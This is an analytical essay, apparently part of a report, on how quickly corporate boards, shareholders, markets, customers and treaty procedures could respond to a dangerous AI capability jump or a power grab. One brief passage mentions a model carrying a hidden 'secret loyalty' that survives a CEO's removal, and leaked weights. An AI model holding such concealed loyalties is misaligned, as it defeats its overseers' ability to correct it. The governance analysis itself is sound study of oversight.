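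The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained members of their company for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. Ordinary shareholders would gain real votes, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, with only some up for election each year. Shareholders would need at least two annual meetings to replace most of the directors they elect. Staggered terms protect a company from a sudden takeover, but they would also protect a bad board from its shareholders.

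### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI has no public shareholders yet and has reportedly postponed its listing to 2027. Since a restructuring in October 2025, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation has been able to appoint and remove the directors of the company that develops the models. At the time of the restructuring, the foundation owned about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%.

On paper, the foundation can act faster than Anthropic's trust, because it controls every seat on the board and does not need another committee's consent. But nearly all of its directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring, so they would have been checking themselves. The foundation's safety and security committee is more independent, since its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has no vote on the company's board. The committee can order the company to hold back a model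 even if it meets the company's own risk limits, and it can do this without removing anyone or waiting for a shareholder meeting. But this power applies only to releases, and a company can use a model internally before releasing it.

### Two chief executives who came back

Boards can decide quickly, but their decisions may not last. In two of the best-known removals at AI companies, the chief executive returned to his job.

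OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision, and Microsoft, the largest investor, heard about it only minutes before the public did. At the time, a charity's board had full control of OpenAI, and no investor could vote it out. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. By the night of 21 November the directors had agreed to bring Altman back. Three of the four who had removed him left the board.

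Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, faced a security scandal unrelated to any AI capability. On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a woman close to the chief executive, Jensen Huang, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. She had worked for a Singapore company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. On 8 November Huang acknowledged an affair with her, and the board opened an investigation. According to Lau and colleagues, he resigned on 12 November as the board reportedly prepared to remove him.

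Nvidia's board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back. President Trump and Vice President Vance then pressed the directors to reinstate him, and by 23 November the board had done so. The episode took less than four weeks, and Nvidia's next annual meeting, usually held in June, was still months away.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the board did | Dismissed the chief executive | Reportedly prepared to dismiss him, and he resigned |
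| Why | Loss of trust in what he told the directors | A security scandal |
| Who pressed for his return | Employees, Microsoft and other investors | The president and vice president |
| Who reversed the decision | The directors, most of whom then left | The directors |
| Time until he was back | Under five days | 11 days |

No shareholder vote or court overturned either decision. The directors changed their minds under pressure from people who had no formal power to overrule them. OpenAI's employees could destroy much of the company's value by leaving, and the government decides which chips Nvidia may export.

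Removals at other companies have lasted. Pat Gelsinger left as Intel's chief executive in December 2024 after the board lost confidence in him, and he did not return. At Uber, five large investors demanded Travis Kalanick's resignation in June 2017. He resigned within a day, although he and his allies held a great deal of voting power. Neither man's staff threatened to leave in large numbers to keep him. The two reversals suggest that a popular founder with powerful friends is difficult to remove even when the board has the legal right, but they do not prove that removals at AI companies always fail.

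OpenAI's directors also gave staff and investors few details about why they had removed Altman. A law firm's review later found that they had acted within their powers but that his conduct had not required his removal. Directors who removed someone over a dangerous AI model would also have trouble explaining their decision, because much of their evidence would be confidential and technical. They might also learn of the danger late. Helen Toner, one of the four who voted to dismiss Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

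### Which of them could act quickly

The estimates below are for Anthropic, where the rights are unusually well documented. They count time from when each group learns of a danger and assume that its members agree on what to do.

| Who | How soon they could act | Whom they could act against | What could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public shareholders | 2028 for a proposal from someone who bought at the listing | Management, by request only | The founders' votes |
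| The trust | Days | The three directors it freely chooses, and a fourth with the committee's consent | The founders, if the employees support them |
| The board | Hours to days | The chief executive and other managers, or a single training run or release | Resignations by staff, or pressure from the government |
| The founders, if four agree | Days to months, depending on when they can hold a vote | The three directors elected by shareholders | Their own part in the decision |

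A chief executive who acted alone and against the other founders' wishes would face the strongest check. The board could dismiss him within a day, and the founders would have no reason to rescue him. If the founders supported him, he would have a much better chance of keeping his job, because they elect three directors and could try to block a change in a fourth seat. The trust would then need all of its own directors to vote for his removal, and enough staff to stay afterwards.

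A board can act quickly, which is most useful when the problem can be undone. Directors who learned that a training run had gone wrong could stop it that evening, and a later board could restart it if the decision was mistaken. Acting quickly would not help once model weights had leaked. Dismissing the chief executive would not remove a secret loyalty from a model, and the next chief executive might not know it was there.

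Shareholders and company boards have no power over a government that wants to misuse AI. A president planning a power grab might need an AI company's help, and its directors could refuse. But Nvidia's directors publicly ruled out Huang's return and then reversed themselves within a week, after the president pressed them. That matter was far less important to him than keeping power would be.

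## Stock, bond and customer markets

Nvidia's directors changed their minds within a week under pressure from President Trump. Trump himself had backed down just as quickly in April 2025 after investors sold US government bonds, which they could do without a place on a ballot or a founder's consent.

Market prices can adjust to news within hours, but a company or government changes course only when the new price makes something it needs more expensive or harder to get, which can take days or years.

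### From a falling price to a decision

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that nearly matched OpenAI's best and seemed to have cost far less to train. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17% as investors feared that AI developers would need fewer chips. The company lost $589 billion in market value, more than twice the previous one-day record for any US company (Bloomberg, in The Edge Singapore). Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each fell by more than 10% at some point that day (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*).

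The fall took hours, but it came a week after the news, and DeepSeek had published the low training cost of an earlier model in December. Investors took time to work out what public information meant, even for one of the world's most heavily traded shares.

The fall in Nvidia's share price also changed little. Within two weeks, Alphabet announced plans to spend about $75 billion in 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, much of it on data centres and chips. By June, Nvidia's share price was back above its level before the fall. Nvidia had done nothing that investors wanted to correct, so the case can show how fast prices move but not whether they discipline companies.

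When an investor sells a share, another investor buys it, and the company's cash doesn't change. A lower share price affects managers only indirectly. The table lists the main routes and their typical timings.

| Route | When managers feel it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of capital: new shares raise less money, and new loans cost more | The next time the company raises money | Cash reserves and existing loans at fixed rates |
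| Share awards: staff pay loses value | Over months, as people leave or ask for more | Rivals' shares often fall at the same time |
| Lenders' conditions: a weaker company breaches the terms of a loan | Often at a quarterly test | Strong borrowers accept few conditions |
| Lost customers: revenue falls | Within a month for subscriptions, at renewal for longer contracts | The cost of switching, or a lack of good alternatives |

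Higher borrowing costs are a weak check on the richest companies. In the Mercatus Center podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the economist mentions a recent Meta bond of about $27 billion. One extra percentage point of interest on that sum would cost Meta $270 million a year, or about 0.1% of its 2025 revenue. The same rate increase would hurt a smaller company that borrows to build data centres much more.

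### Two governments that gave way

On 23 September 2022, Liz Truss's new British government announced £45 billion of tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. The pound fell by about 4% against the dollar that day, and investors sold British government bonds. When a bond's price falls, its yield rises, so the government has to pay more to borrow.

Pension funds made the fall worse. Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, explained in a letter to Parliament that many funds had borrowed to hold long-dated government bonds. As bond prices fell, the funds lost much of their safety margin and had to find more cash quickly or sell bonds, which would have pushed prices down further and forced more sales. Fund managers warned the Bank that they might have to sell at least £50 billion of bonds in a market that normally traded £12 billion a day. On 28 September the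 Bank started buying bonds, and the yield on 30-year bonds fell by more than a percentage point that day.

The Bank had promised to buy only until 14 October. Truss dismissed her finance minister, Kwasi Kwarteng, that day. His successor scrapped nearly all the tax cuts three days later, and Truss announced her resignation on 20 October.

Trump announced tariffs on almost every country on 2 April 2025. Share prices plunged, and by 8 April the S&P 500 was 19% below its February peak (PolitiFact's *What is the bond market and why is it so important*). Investors usually buy US government bonds when shares fall, which lowers yields. At first they did, and the 10-year yield dropped to 4.01% on 4 April, but by 9 April it had climbed to about 4.5%. That afternoon, about 13 hours after the highest tariffs took effect, Trump paused most of them for 90 days (InvestmentNews' *Bond markets are reacting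 violently to tariff pause*).

| | Britain, 2022 | United States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 23 September | 2 April |
| First retreat | 3 October, after 10 days | 9 April, after 7 days |
| What the government gave up | First the cut in the top tax rate, then nearly all the tax cuts | The higher tariffs on most countries, for 90 days |
| What it kept | A few measures | A 10% tariff on most imports, and higher tariffs on China |
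| Change of leader | New prime minister on 25 October | None |

Trump said he acted because people were getting "yippy". The economist Jeremy Stein (2025) thought there could be "little doubt" that worries about the bond market drove the decision. Tully (2025), in *Why bond yields, not crashing stocks, were the ‘pain point’*, wrote that falling share prices had not seemed to bother Trump much. According to media reports, his treasury secretary had raised the bond sales with him that morning. Business leaders were also pressing him, so bond investors may not have been the only influence.

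Both governments had to keep borrowing. The US federal deficit was $2.1 trillion over the previous 12 months, according to the market analyst Ed Yardeni. If the rise of about half a percentage point had lasted and applied to all of that borrowing, it would have added only about $10 billion a year in interest. That cost would have grown as old debt came due, but too slowly to explain a retreat within a week. The governments more likely feared what might follow, such as forced sales, more expensive mortgages for voters, and a loss of confidence among investors that their bonds were safe.

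It is harder to say whether investors judged the policies correctly. *Did Liz Truss Crash the Economy* (2025), a report by the consultancy Europe Economics, argues that the British turmoil did no lasting damage. The economy did not shrink, unemployment stayed close to its historic low, and bond yields and the pound recovered. But by then the Bank had intervened and the government had dropped its plans, so the recovery does not show what would have happened if Truss had persisted.

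In Britain, Conservative members of parliament, not investors, had the power to remove Truss, and they could replace her without a general election. In the United States, nobody had a comparably quick way to remove the president. In February 2026, more than ten months after he announced those tariffs, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law he had used gave him no power to impose them. Bond investors had acted much faster than the court, but they won only a partial and temporary retreat.

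Investors would have less influence over someone seizing power. A leader who expects to rule without elections has less to fear from voters with expensive mortgages, and may accept a poorer country in exchange for control of it. Governments can also close markets, as Russia did for almost a month after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Markets may also already be closed, as Seoul's stock exchange was for the night during all six hours of Yoon's martial law.

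### Customers who leave

Customers can put direct pressure on an AI company because their payments are its income. Early in 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over limits on the military use of Claude. On 27 February OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, and many users objected. The app-tracking company Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store that weekend.

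On 2 March Sam Altman said that OpenAI would amend the agreement to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. The response took only about three days, but some of OpenAI's own employees had also criticised the agreement, and the company did not cancel it.

The number of people who left was probably small. A boycott campaign called QuitGPT claimed in early March that 1.5 million people had taken part, but that count included people who had only pledged to leave or shared its messages. OpenAI had recently reported more than 50 million paying subscribers, so it would have lost about 3% of them even if all 1.5 million had been subscribers who cancelled. The daily uninstall figure also does not show how many people came back.

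U.S. sales of Bud Light fell by roughly a quarter after a boycott began in April 2023, and they stayed low for months. Drinkers could buy a similar beer from the same shelf. ChatGPT's individual users can switch almost as easily, but a business that has built its software around one company's models has to test a replacement first. Losing government customers may hurt an AI company most, but governments may also be the least likely to leave over a dangerous capability, since some of them want it.

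### How long a rich company can hold out

Anthropic's accounts show how far reserves can delay this pressure. According to The Tech Portal, the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026. In the third quarter it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so its operating costs were about $17.5 billion. The table shows how long the reserves would last if revenue fell suddenly, costs stayed at that level and Anthropic raised no new money.

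| Fall in revenue | Shortfall per quarter | Time until the reserves ran out |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | $4.8 billion | Almost 7 years |
| Half | $9.0 billion | About 3.6 years |
| All of it | $17.5 billion | Almost 2 years |

Anthropic could have continued for almost two years with no customers, long enough for METR's time horizon to double five or six times at the four-month rate. In November it also raised $107.3 billion by selling shares, including $26 billion from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Most of these companies make or supply the computing power that AI developers buy. Such investors have a reason to keep funding a developer after others lose confidence, because some of the money comes back to them as sales.

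The table is too optimistic in one respect, because Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Only $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, but the company needs rapid growth or new investors to pay for the rest. A loss of confidence lasting a few months might therefore barely affect Anthropic's research, but one lasting several years could be very serious for the company.

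Staff may react sooner than creditors. Much of their pay is in shares, so a scandal that hurt only Anthropic would make rivals' offers more attractive. The listing terms bar most existing shareholders from selling all their shares for up to 180 days, and the founders for up to 365. Employees who lose confidence can resign during that time but cannot sell most of their shares first.

### When investors reward the danger

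Fast market pressure is useful only if it pushes in the right direction. Suppose a new model adds $100 billion to the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion, but brings a 1% chance of a disaster that would bankrupt the company and cost the world $20 trillion. Shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected gain is about $84 billion, while the expected cost to the world is $200 billion. The share price would therefore rise even if investors understood the risk perfectly.

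A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies might object to the risks an AI company takes, since a disaster would hurt its other investments too. But if the fund sells its shares, someone who cares only about the AI company's profits can buy them. Voting would give the fund more influence than selling if the founders did not hold most of the votes.

Anthropic's listing is an imperfect real example. On 10 November 2026, the company told investors that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up its own development. The same day, it set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, and eight days later it sold the shares at $83. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they closed the first day of trading at just over $97, although worries about the outlook for AI had pushed major US share indexes to seven-month lows. The journalist Andrew Moran points out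 that Dario Amodei had urged the industry to slow down only two months earlier.

Buyers had other reasons to want the shares, such as a 47% rise in revenue in one quarter. The offer valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it might have to issue, which was less than the $2 trillion investors had discussed in early October. So the warning may have lowered Anthropic's valuation, but it did not keep investors away.

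Investors could also slow AI development for reasons unrelated to safety. Moran attributes the recent weakness in AI shares to heavy spending, weaker demand and investors who want returns. If companies then found it harder to pay for data centres, AI capabilities might grow more slowly. The pressure would disappear as soon as profits improved, even if a more dangerous model had improved them.

Prices can also react to a bad argument. In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published an essay in the form of a memo from June 2028, in which AI had replaced so many office workers that consumer spending collapsed. Share prices fell after the essay went viral, though other news may have contributed. Halperin found its economics unconvincing, because whatever companies produce becomes somebody's income.

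### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose long-term real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation, as a better signal than share prices. They argue that these rates would rise sharply if investors expected transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They consider two extremes, one in which AI raises global economic growth above 30% a year and one in which it kills everyone. People who expect either to be far richer soon or to die soon have little reason to save, and with fewer savers, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

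Economists call the standard version of this argument the Ramsey rule. With a yearly chance of extinction added, it is

r = ρ + m + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ people's impatience, m the yearly chance of extinction and g the expected growth of consumption. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to someone who already has plenty. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, while growth of 30% gives 31%.

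Share prices would be harder to interpret. Faster growth may raise them, but higher interest rates reduce the present value of future profits, and extinction would make shares worthless.

Chow and his co-authors tested the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. In all four countries, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found a similar link using professional forecasts of inflation in 89 countries. None of these countries has sustained growth near 30% a year for a decade or more, so the test supports the direction of the effect but provides little evidence of its size when growth is that fast.

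In a forum post that made an earlier version of the argument, Chow and colleagues concluded from the low rates of the time that either transformative AI was unlikely for another 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong. In March 2026 the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in at least 20 years but still far below what it would be if investors were sure such AI was coming. Halperin concluded that financial markets were not predicting such AI with much confidence.

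That conclusion holds for confident predictions but is much weaker for moderate ones. A bond that pays out in h years is worth almost nothing to people who will be dead or immensely rich by then. If the chance of either outcome by then is p, the bond's price falls by a fraction p, and its yearly yield rises by about −ln(1 − p)/h. The table applies this formula, holding everything else constant.

| Chance of an extreme outcome before the bond matures | Rise in the 10-year real rate | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
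|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 percentage points | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |

If investors thought extreme change within ten years was as likely as not, the effect on interest rates would be obvious. But if they saw only a 10% chance within 30 years, the 30-year rate would rise by less than half a point. Halperin estimates that long-term rates have risen by 3 to 4 points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of inflation and central banks' response to it, so a modest fear of catastrophe could easily go unnoticed.

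### What bond yields have done around new models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around those dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. Allowing for the number of bonds tested, only about 4% of those sets gave equally extreme results over the 15 trading days before and after each date. Over 30 days on each side, the figure was 13%, too high to rule out chance.

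These falls are the opposite of what Chow and his co-authors' theory would predict for good news about AI. They were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Under a simple version of the theory, the falls imply that an average release lowered expected yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points.

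Several explanations would make the falls compatible with faster AI progress:

- Caleb Maresca's model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), raises growth from 2% to 11% but lowers the safe interest rate to almost zero. AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, and the others, who fear losing out, want safe bonds. In an earlier model by Maresca (2025), expectations of transformative AI push rates up instead.
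- The economists Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that growth makes government debt safer. When the economy grows faster, US tax revenue rises much more than spending. They calculate that 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year would make the debt worth $1.3 trillion more.
- The list of releases may be too narrow. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added models whose weights anyone can download. Yields rose by about 0.1 points around those releases and fell by about as much around the others, so the overall effect was close to zero.

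Björkegren's result casts the most doubt on using yields as a signal. Yields moved in opposite directions after open and closed model releases, although the two kinds of model use similar technology and Metaculus forecasts moved in much the same way after both. If yields responded to the pace of AI progress, they should have moved in the same direction. They may instead have responded to who would profit from each model, or to something unrelated that happened at about the same time.

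The longer record is no clearer. Estimates of the natural real interest rate, the rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, added up the changes in four such estimates during the three-day periods around AI releases and found that the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about AI therefore does not explain the rise. News about government deficits or central bank policy does not explain it either, so most of the rise remains unexplained.

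### Whether prices would give early warning

Even if economists settled these disputes, a rise in interest rates could mean that investors expected either great wealth or great harm, because both expectations push rates up. A rise would also put little pressure on the people causing the danger, because it would make borrowing more expensive for hospitals and homebuyers as well as AI developers.

Comparing the prices of different assets would not distinguish the two outcomes either. Andrews and Farboodi show that the relative price of two assets that pay out on the same date cannot reveal the chance of extinction, because both would be worthless afterwards. Traders who expected extinction would have little reason to bet on it, because they could not collect.

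Prices reflect smaller dangers better, but only after investors learn of and understand them. Boeing's shares fell by almost 7% on the day a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, but by 1 March 2019 they had reached a record high. Nine days later a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, and investigators eventually found that the same flight-control software had contributed to both accidents. Investors had known about the first crash for more than four months without recognising the danger. Prices would be even less likely to reflect the dangers of an AI company's unreleased models, because the employees who know about them usually cannot legally trade on the information.

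## Treaty review conferences and faster treaty procedures

Unlike investors, who can sell a company's shares without anyone's permission, governments reviewing a treaty often need the consent of the government they want to criticise. Full review conferences for the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) take place only once every five years. Some other treaty procedures take days or months.

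### How a five-yearly review works

The NPT came into force in 1970 and has about 190 members. It allows only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to have nuclear weapons. In return, those five promise to negotiate on disarmament, and every member may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely and decided to hold a review conference every five years.

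In each of the three years before a conference, a preparatory committee open to all members meets for about two weeks. It settles the agenda and tries, usually without success, to agree on recommendations. The conference lasts four weeks. Committees on disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses negotiate parts of a final document, and the conference president puts together a draft.

The conference's rules allow a two-thirds vote if members cannot reach consensus, but no conference has adopted a final document that way. Even if a majority outvoted a nuclear-armed state, it could not make that state carry out the decision.

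The final document does not amend the treaty. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of members, including all five nuclear-armed members and every member on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It then binds only the states that ratify it. Members have never amended the treaty, and they can easily abandon promises made in a final document. For example, in May 2000 the United States joined a consensus in favour of preserving its missile defence treaty with Russia, but nineteen months later it announced that it was leaving that treaty.

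### Three failures in a row

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed on a full review document in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010, and have failed to agree at every conference since. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. The next review, which the pandemic delayed from 2020 to 2022, failed because Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

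The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without a vote or a formal objection. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the main obstacle was a sentence in the eight-page draft stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American diplomats insisted on keeping it, and Iran refused to accept it. Iran also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The president, Vietnam's ambassador Do Hung Viet, saw that there was no consensus and did not put the draft forward.

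Negotiators had already greatly weakened the draft. Geo News (2026) reported that they had removed a reference to Iran's breach of its obligations, all concern about North Korea's nuclear programme, and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a new limit on their arsenals. The last such limit, New START, had expired in February. Even a successful conference would therefore have done little to hold these governments to account.

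Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional dispute deadlocked each of the three conferences, and argues that reviews should not focus on such disputes. That would make agreement easier, but Iran's breach was one of the most serious compliance questions before the conference, and setting it aside would mean reviewing the treaty without discussing a major violation of it.

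If members keep to the five-year interval, the next conference will be in 2031 and preparatory meetings will start in 2028. In November, Khotcholava found that members were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses (*The fault lines that persist six months on*, 2026).

### North Korea's withdrawal

A member may leave the NPT if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the United Nations Security Council three months' notice, which gives them time to respond.

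North Korea gave notice in March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it claimed that it had to wait only the one remaining day.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2002 | IAEA inspectors leave North Korea on the government's orders |
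| 10 January 2003 | North Korea announces that it will leave the treaty the next day |
| 12 February 2003 | The IAEA's board reports North Korea to the Security Council |
| 9 April 2003 | The Security Council discusses the withdrawal and takes no action |
| 28 April to 9 May 2003 | NPT members hold a preparatory meeting |
| End of June 2003 | By its own account, North Korea finishes extracting plutonium from about 8,000 spent fuel rods |
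| 10 February 2005 | North Korea announces that it has nuclear weapons |
| 2 to 27 May 2005 | The review conference ends without agreement |
| 9 October 2006 | North Korea tests a nuclear device |
| 14 October 2006 | The Security Council imposes sanctions |

North Korea had its plutonium about six months after it expelled the inspectors, almost two years before the next review conference. It carried out its first nuclear test 45 months after it announced its withdrawal from the treaty.

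More frequent conferences would probably not have helped. Members met in the spring of 2003, while North Korea was apparently still extracting the plutonium, and the chairman took custody of the country's nameplate so that delegates would not have to argue about whether it was still a member. The Security Council could have met on any day, but China opposed a condemnation. North Korea had announced its withdrawal, so other governments knew about it almost immediately. The delay came because they could not agree on what to do. Once the test had made the danger undeniable, the Security Council acted within five days.

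### What the reviews are for

Defenders can reply that review conferences were never meant to stop an emergency. According to the Arms Control Association, the 2026 conference was supposed to examine how members had kept the treaty, reaffirm their support for it and agree on further steps. The NPT leaves urgent cases to the IAEA and the Security Council.

The reviews have had some success in that narrower role. The 1995 conference made the treaty permanent instead of extending it for a fixed period. A scheduled conference can also prompt a government to disclose information. On the opening day of the 2010 conference, the United States published the size of its nuclear stockpile, 5,113 warheads, after decades of keeping current figures secret. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. No member left the treaty after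 the failed reviews of 2005, 2015 or 2022.

Nobody can say how much of this the reviews achieved, because many countries gave up nuclear weapons when an ally promised to defend them or because the weapons cost too much. Viet called a third failure "disastrous", while experts quoted by Geo News expected the treaty to survive with less legitimacy. The earlier failures suggest the experts are right, at least for the next few years.

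The defence is persuasive about the treaty's long-term health, but it relies on other institutions being able to act in an emergency. Those institutions existed in 2003 and did not stop North Korea. An AI treaty with only a five-yearly review would not even give its members an inspectorate to call on.

### Treaty procedures with shorter deadlines

The IAEA bases the timing of its inspections on how long a government would need to turn nuclear material into a weapon. It does this for a "significant quantity" of material, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

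| Material | Time needed to make weapon parts | IAEA's goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Days to about three weeks | One month |
| Plutonium still in spent reactor fuel | One to three months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | Three months to a year | One year |

These are the agency's planning targets, and members have no legal duty to meet them. Inspectors use them routinely, although they visit less often in countries where the agency has found no sign of hidden material. Even if inspectors meet a target on time, the other members could still respond too late, because a government could turn separated plutonium into weapon parts within a month.

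Inspectors also need access to meet these goals. After Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency. Five months later, inspectors still could not verify its stock of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which they aim to check every month.

Other governments may also respond slowly to what inspectors find. An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA's board did not report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006, and the council imposed its first sanctions on Iran that December, 52 months after the disclosure.

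The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has one of the fastest inspection procedures in any treaty. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections, must give at least 12 hours' notice before its inspectors arrive in the country. Its 41-member executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected government must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival, though it may cover equipment or papers unrelated to chemical weapons. A government that used all the time allowed could therefore keep inspectors out for about five days after receiving the minimum notice.

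No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection. A government that accuses another and finds nothing loses credibility, and may face a demand to open its own sites in return. It may also want to protect spies who supplied its evidence. When someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, Britain blamed Russia but did not request an inspection in Russia. It asked the OPCW to test samples from Salisbury, and 39 days after the attack the organisation confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. The procedure may still deter some violations, though nobody can measure how many.

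Members of the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, can speed up the cuts for a chemical already on its list through an adjustment. An adjustment binds every member without new ratification. Proposals are due at least six months before the members' annual meeting. If members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, as long as it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after the United Nations notifies members.

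Members have used this procedure repeatedly. At their London meeting in June 1990, they replaced a planned 50% cut in the main ozone-damaging chemicals with a complete phase-out by 2000. That adjustment came into force eight months later, in March 1991. At the same meeting they added new chemicals to the treaty, which required an amendment and enough ratifications. The amendment took 25 months to come into force, in August 1992.

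Even an adjustment is slow compared with AI progress. When a concern arises, the next meeting that can still consider it is 12 months away on average, and the decision then takes about eight more months to become binding. In those 20 months, METR's time horizon would double five times at the four-month doubling rate. Ozone policy also had advantages that AI policy may lack, since a few companies made most of the chemicals and were developing substitutes to sell.

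| Procedure | Time limit | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA detection goals | One month to one year, as a target | Routinely, where inspectors have access |
| Challenge inspection | 12 hours' notice, then access within 108 hours of arrival | No known case |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Proposal six months before a meeting, effect six months after notification | Repeatedly since 1990 |
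| NPT withdrawal notice | Three months | North Korea, which claimed to need only one day |

### What exists for AI

At the end of 2026 no treaty on AI has a binding review. The closest to one is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, written by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the European Union (EU). It opened for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it.

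The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and then a waiting period of slightly more than three months (LexBlog). If the remaining four countries ratified on 15 December 2026, it would come into force on 1 April 2027. The first members would have until April 2029 to submit their first reports, by which time METR's horizon would have doubled seven times at the four-month rate.

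The Council of Europe's AI convention has a more flexible review procedure than the NPT. The treaty text (Council of Europe, 2024) sets no fixed interval for conferences of the parties. The organisation's secretary general convenes one whenever necessary, and must do so if a majority of the members ask. The conference could recommend how members should apply the convention, but it could not punish anyone. ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* (2024) called these arrangements "relatively light". Even so, Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) suggests that some governments hesitate to ratify partly because the conference would monitor them and could develop shared expectations of what the convention requires.

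The convention would also leave out much of what matters in a capability jump or a power grab. It does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It mostly excludes research on systems not yet made available for use, so it would largely not apply to an AI company's unreleased models. Members must still exchange information about significant risks that come up in research.

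The United Nations General Assembly created two other bodies in August 2025, and both deal only with civilian uses of AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who write a yearly report on the evidence. Governments, companies and researchers discuss that report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting. The General Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither body can order a government or company to do anything. A yearly report could inform legislators and voters, but it would miss a jump that began just after the panel finished writing.

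### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have the most advanced AI industries. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a dialogue between them on AI risks and benefits, and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' accounts. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

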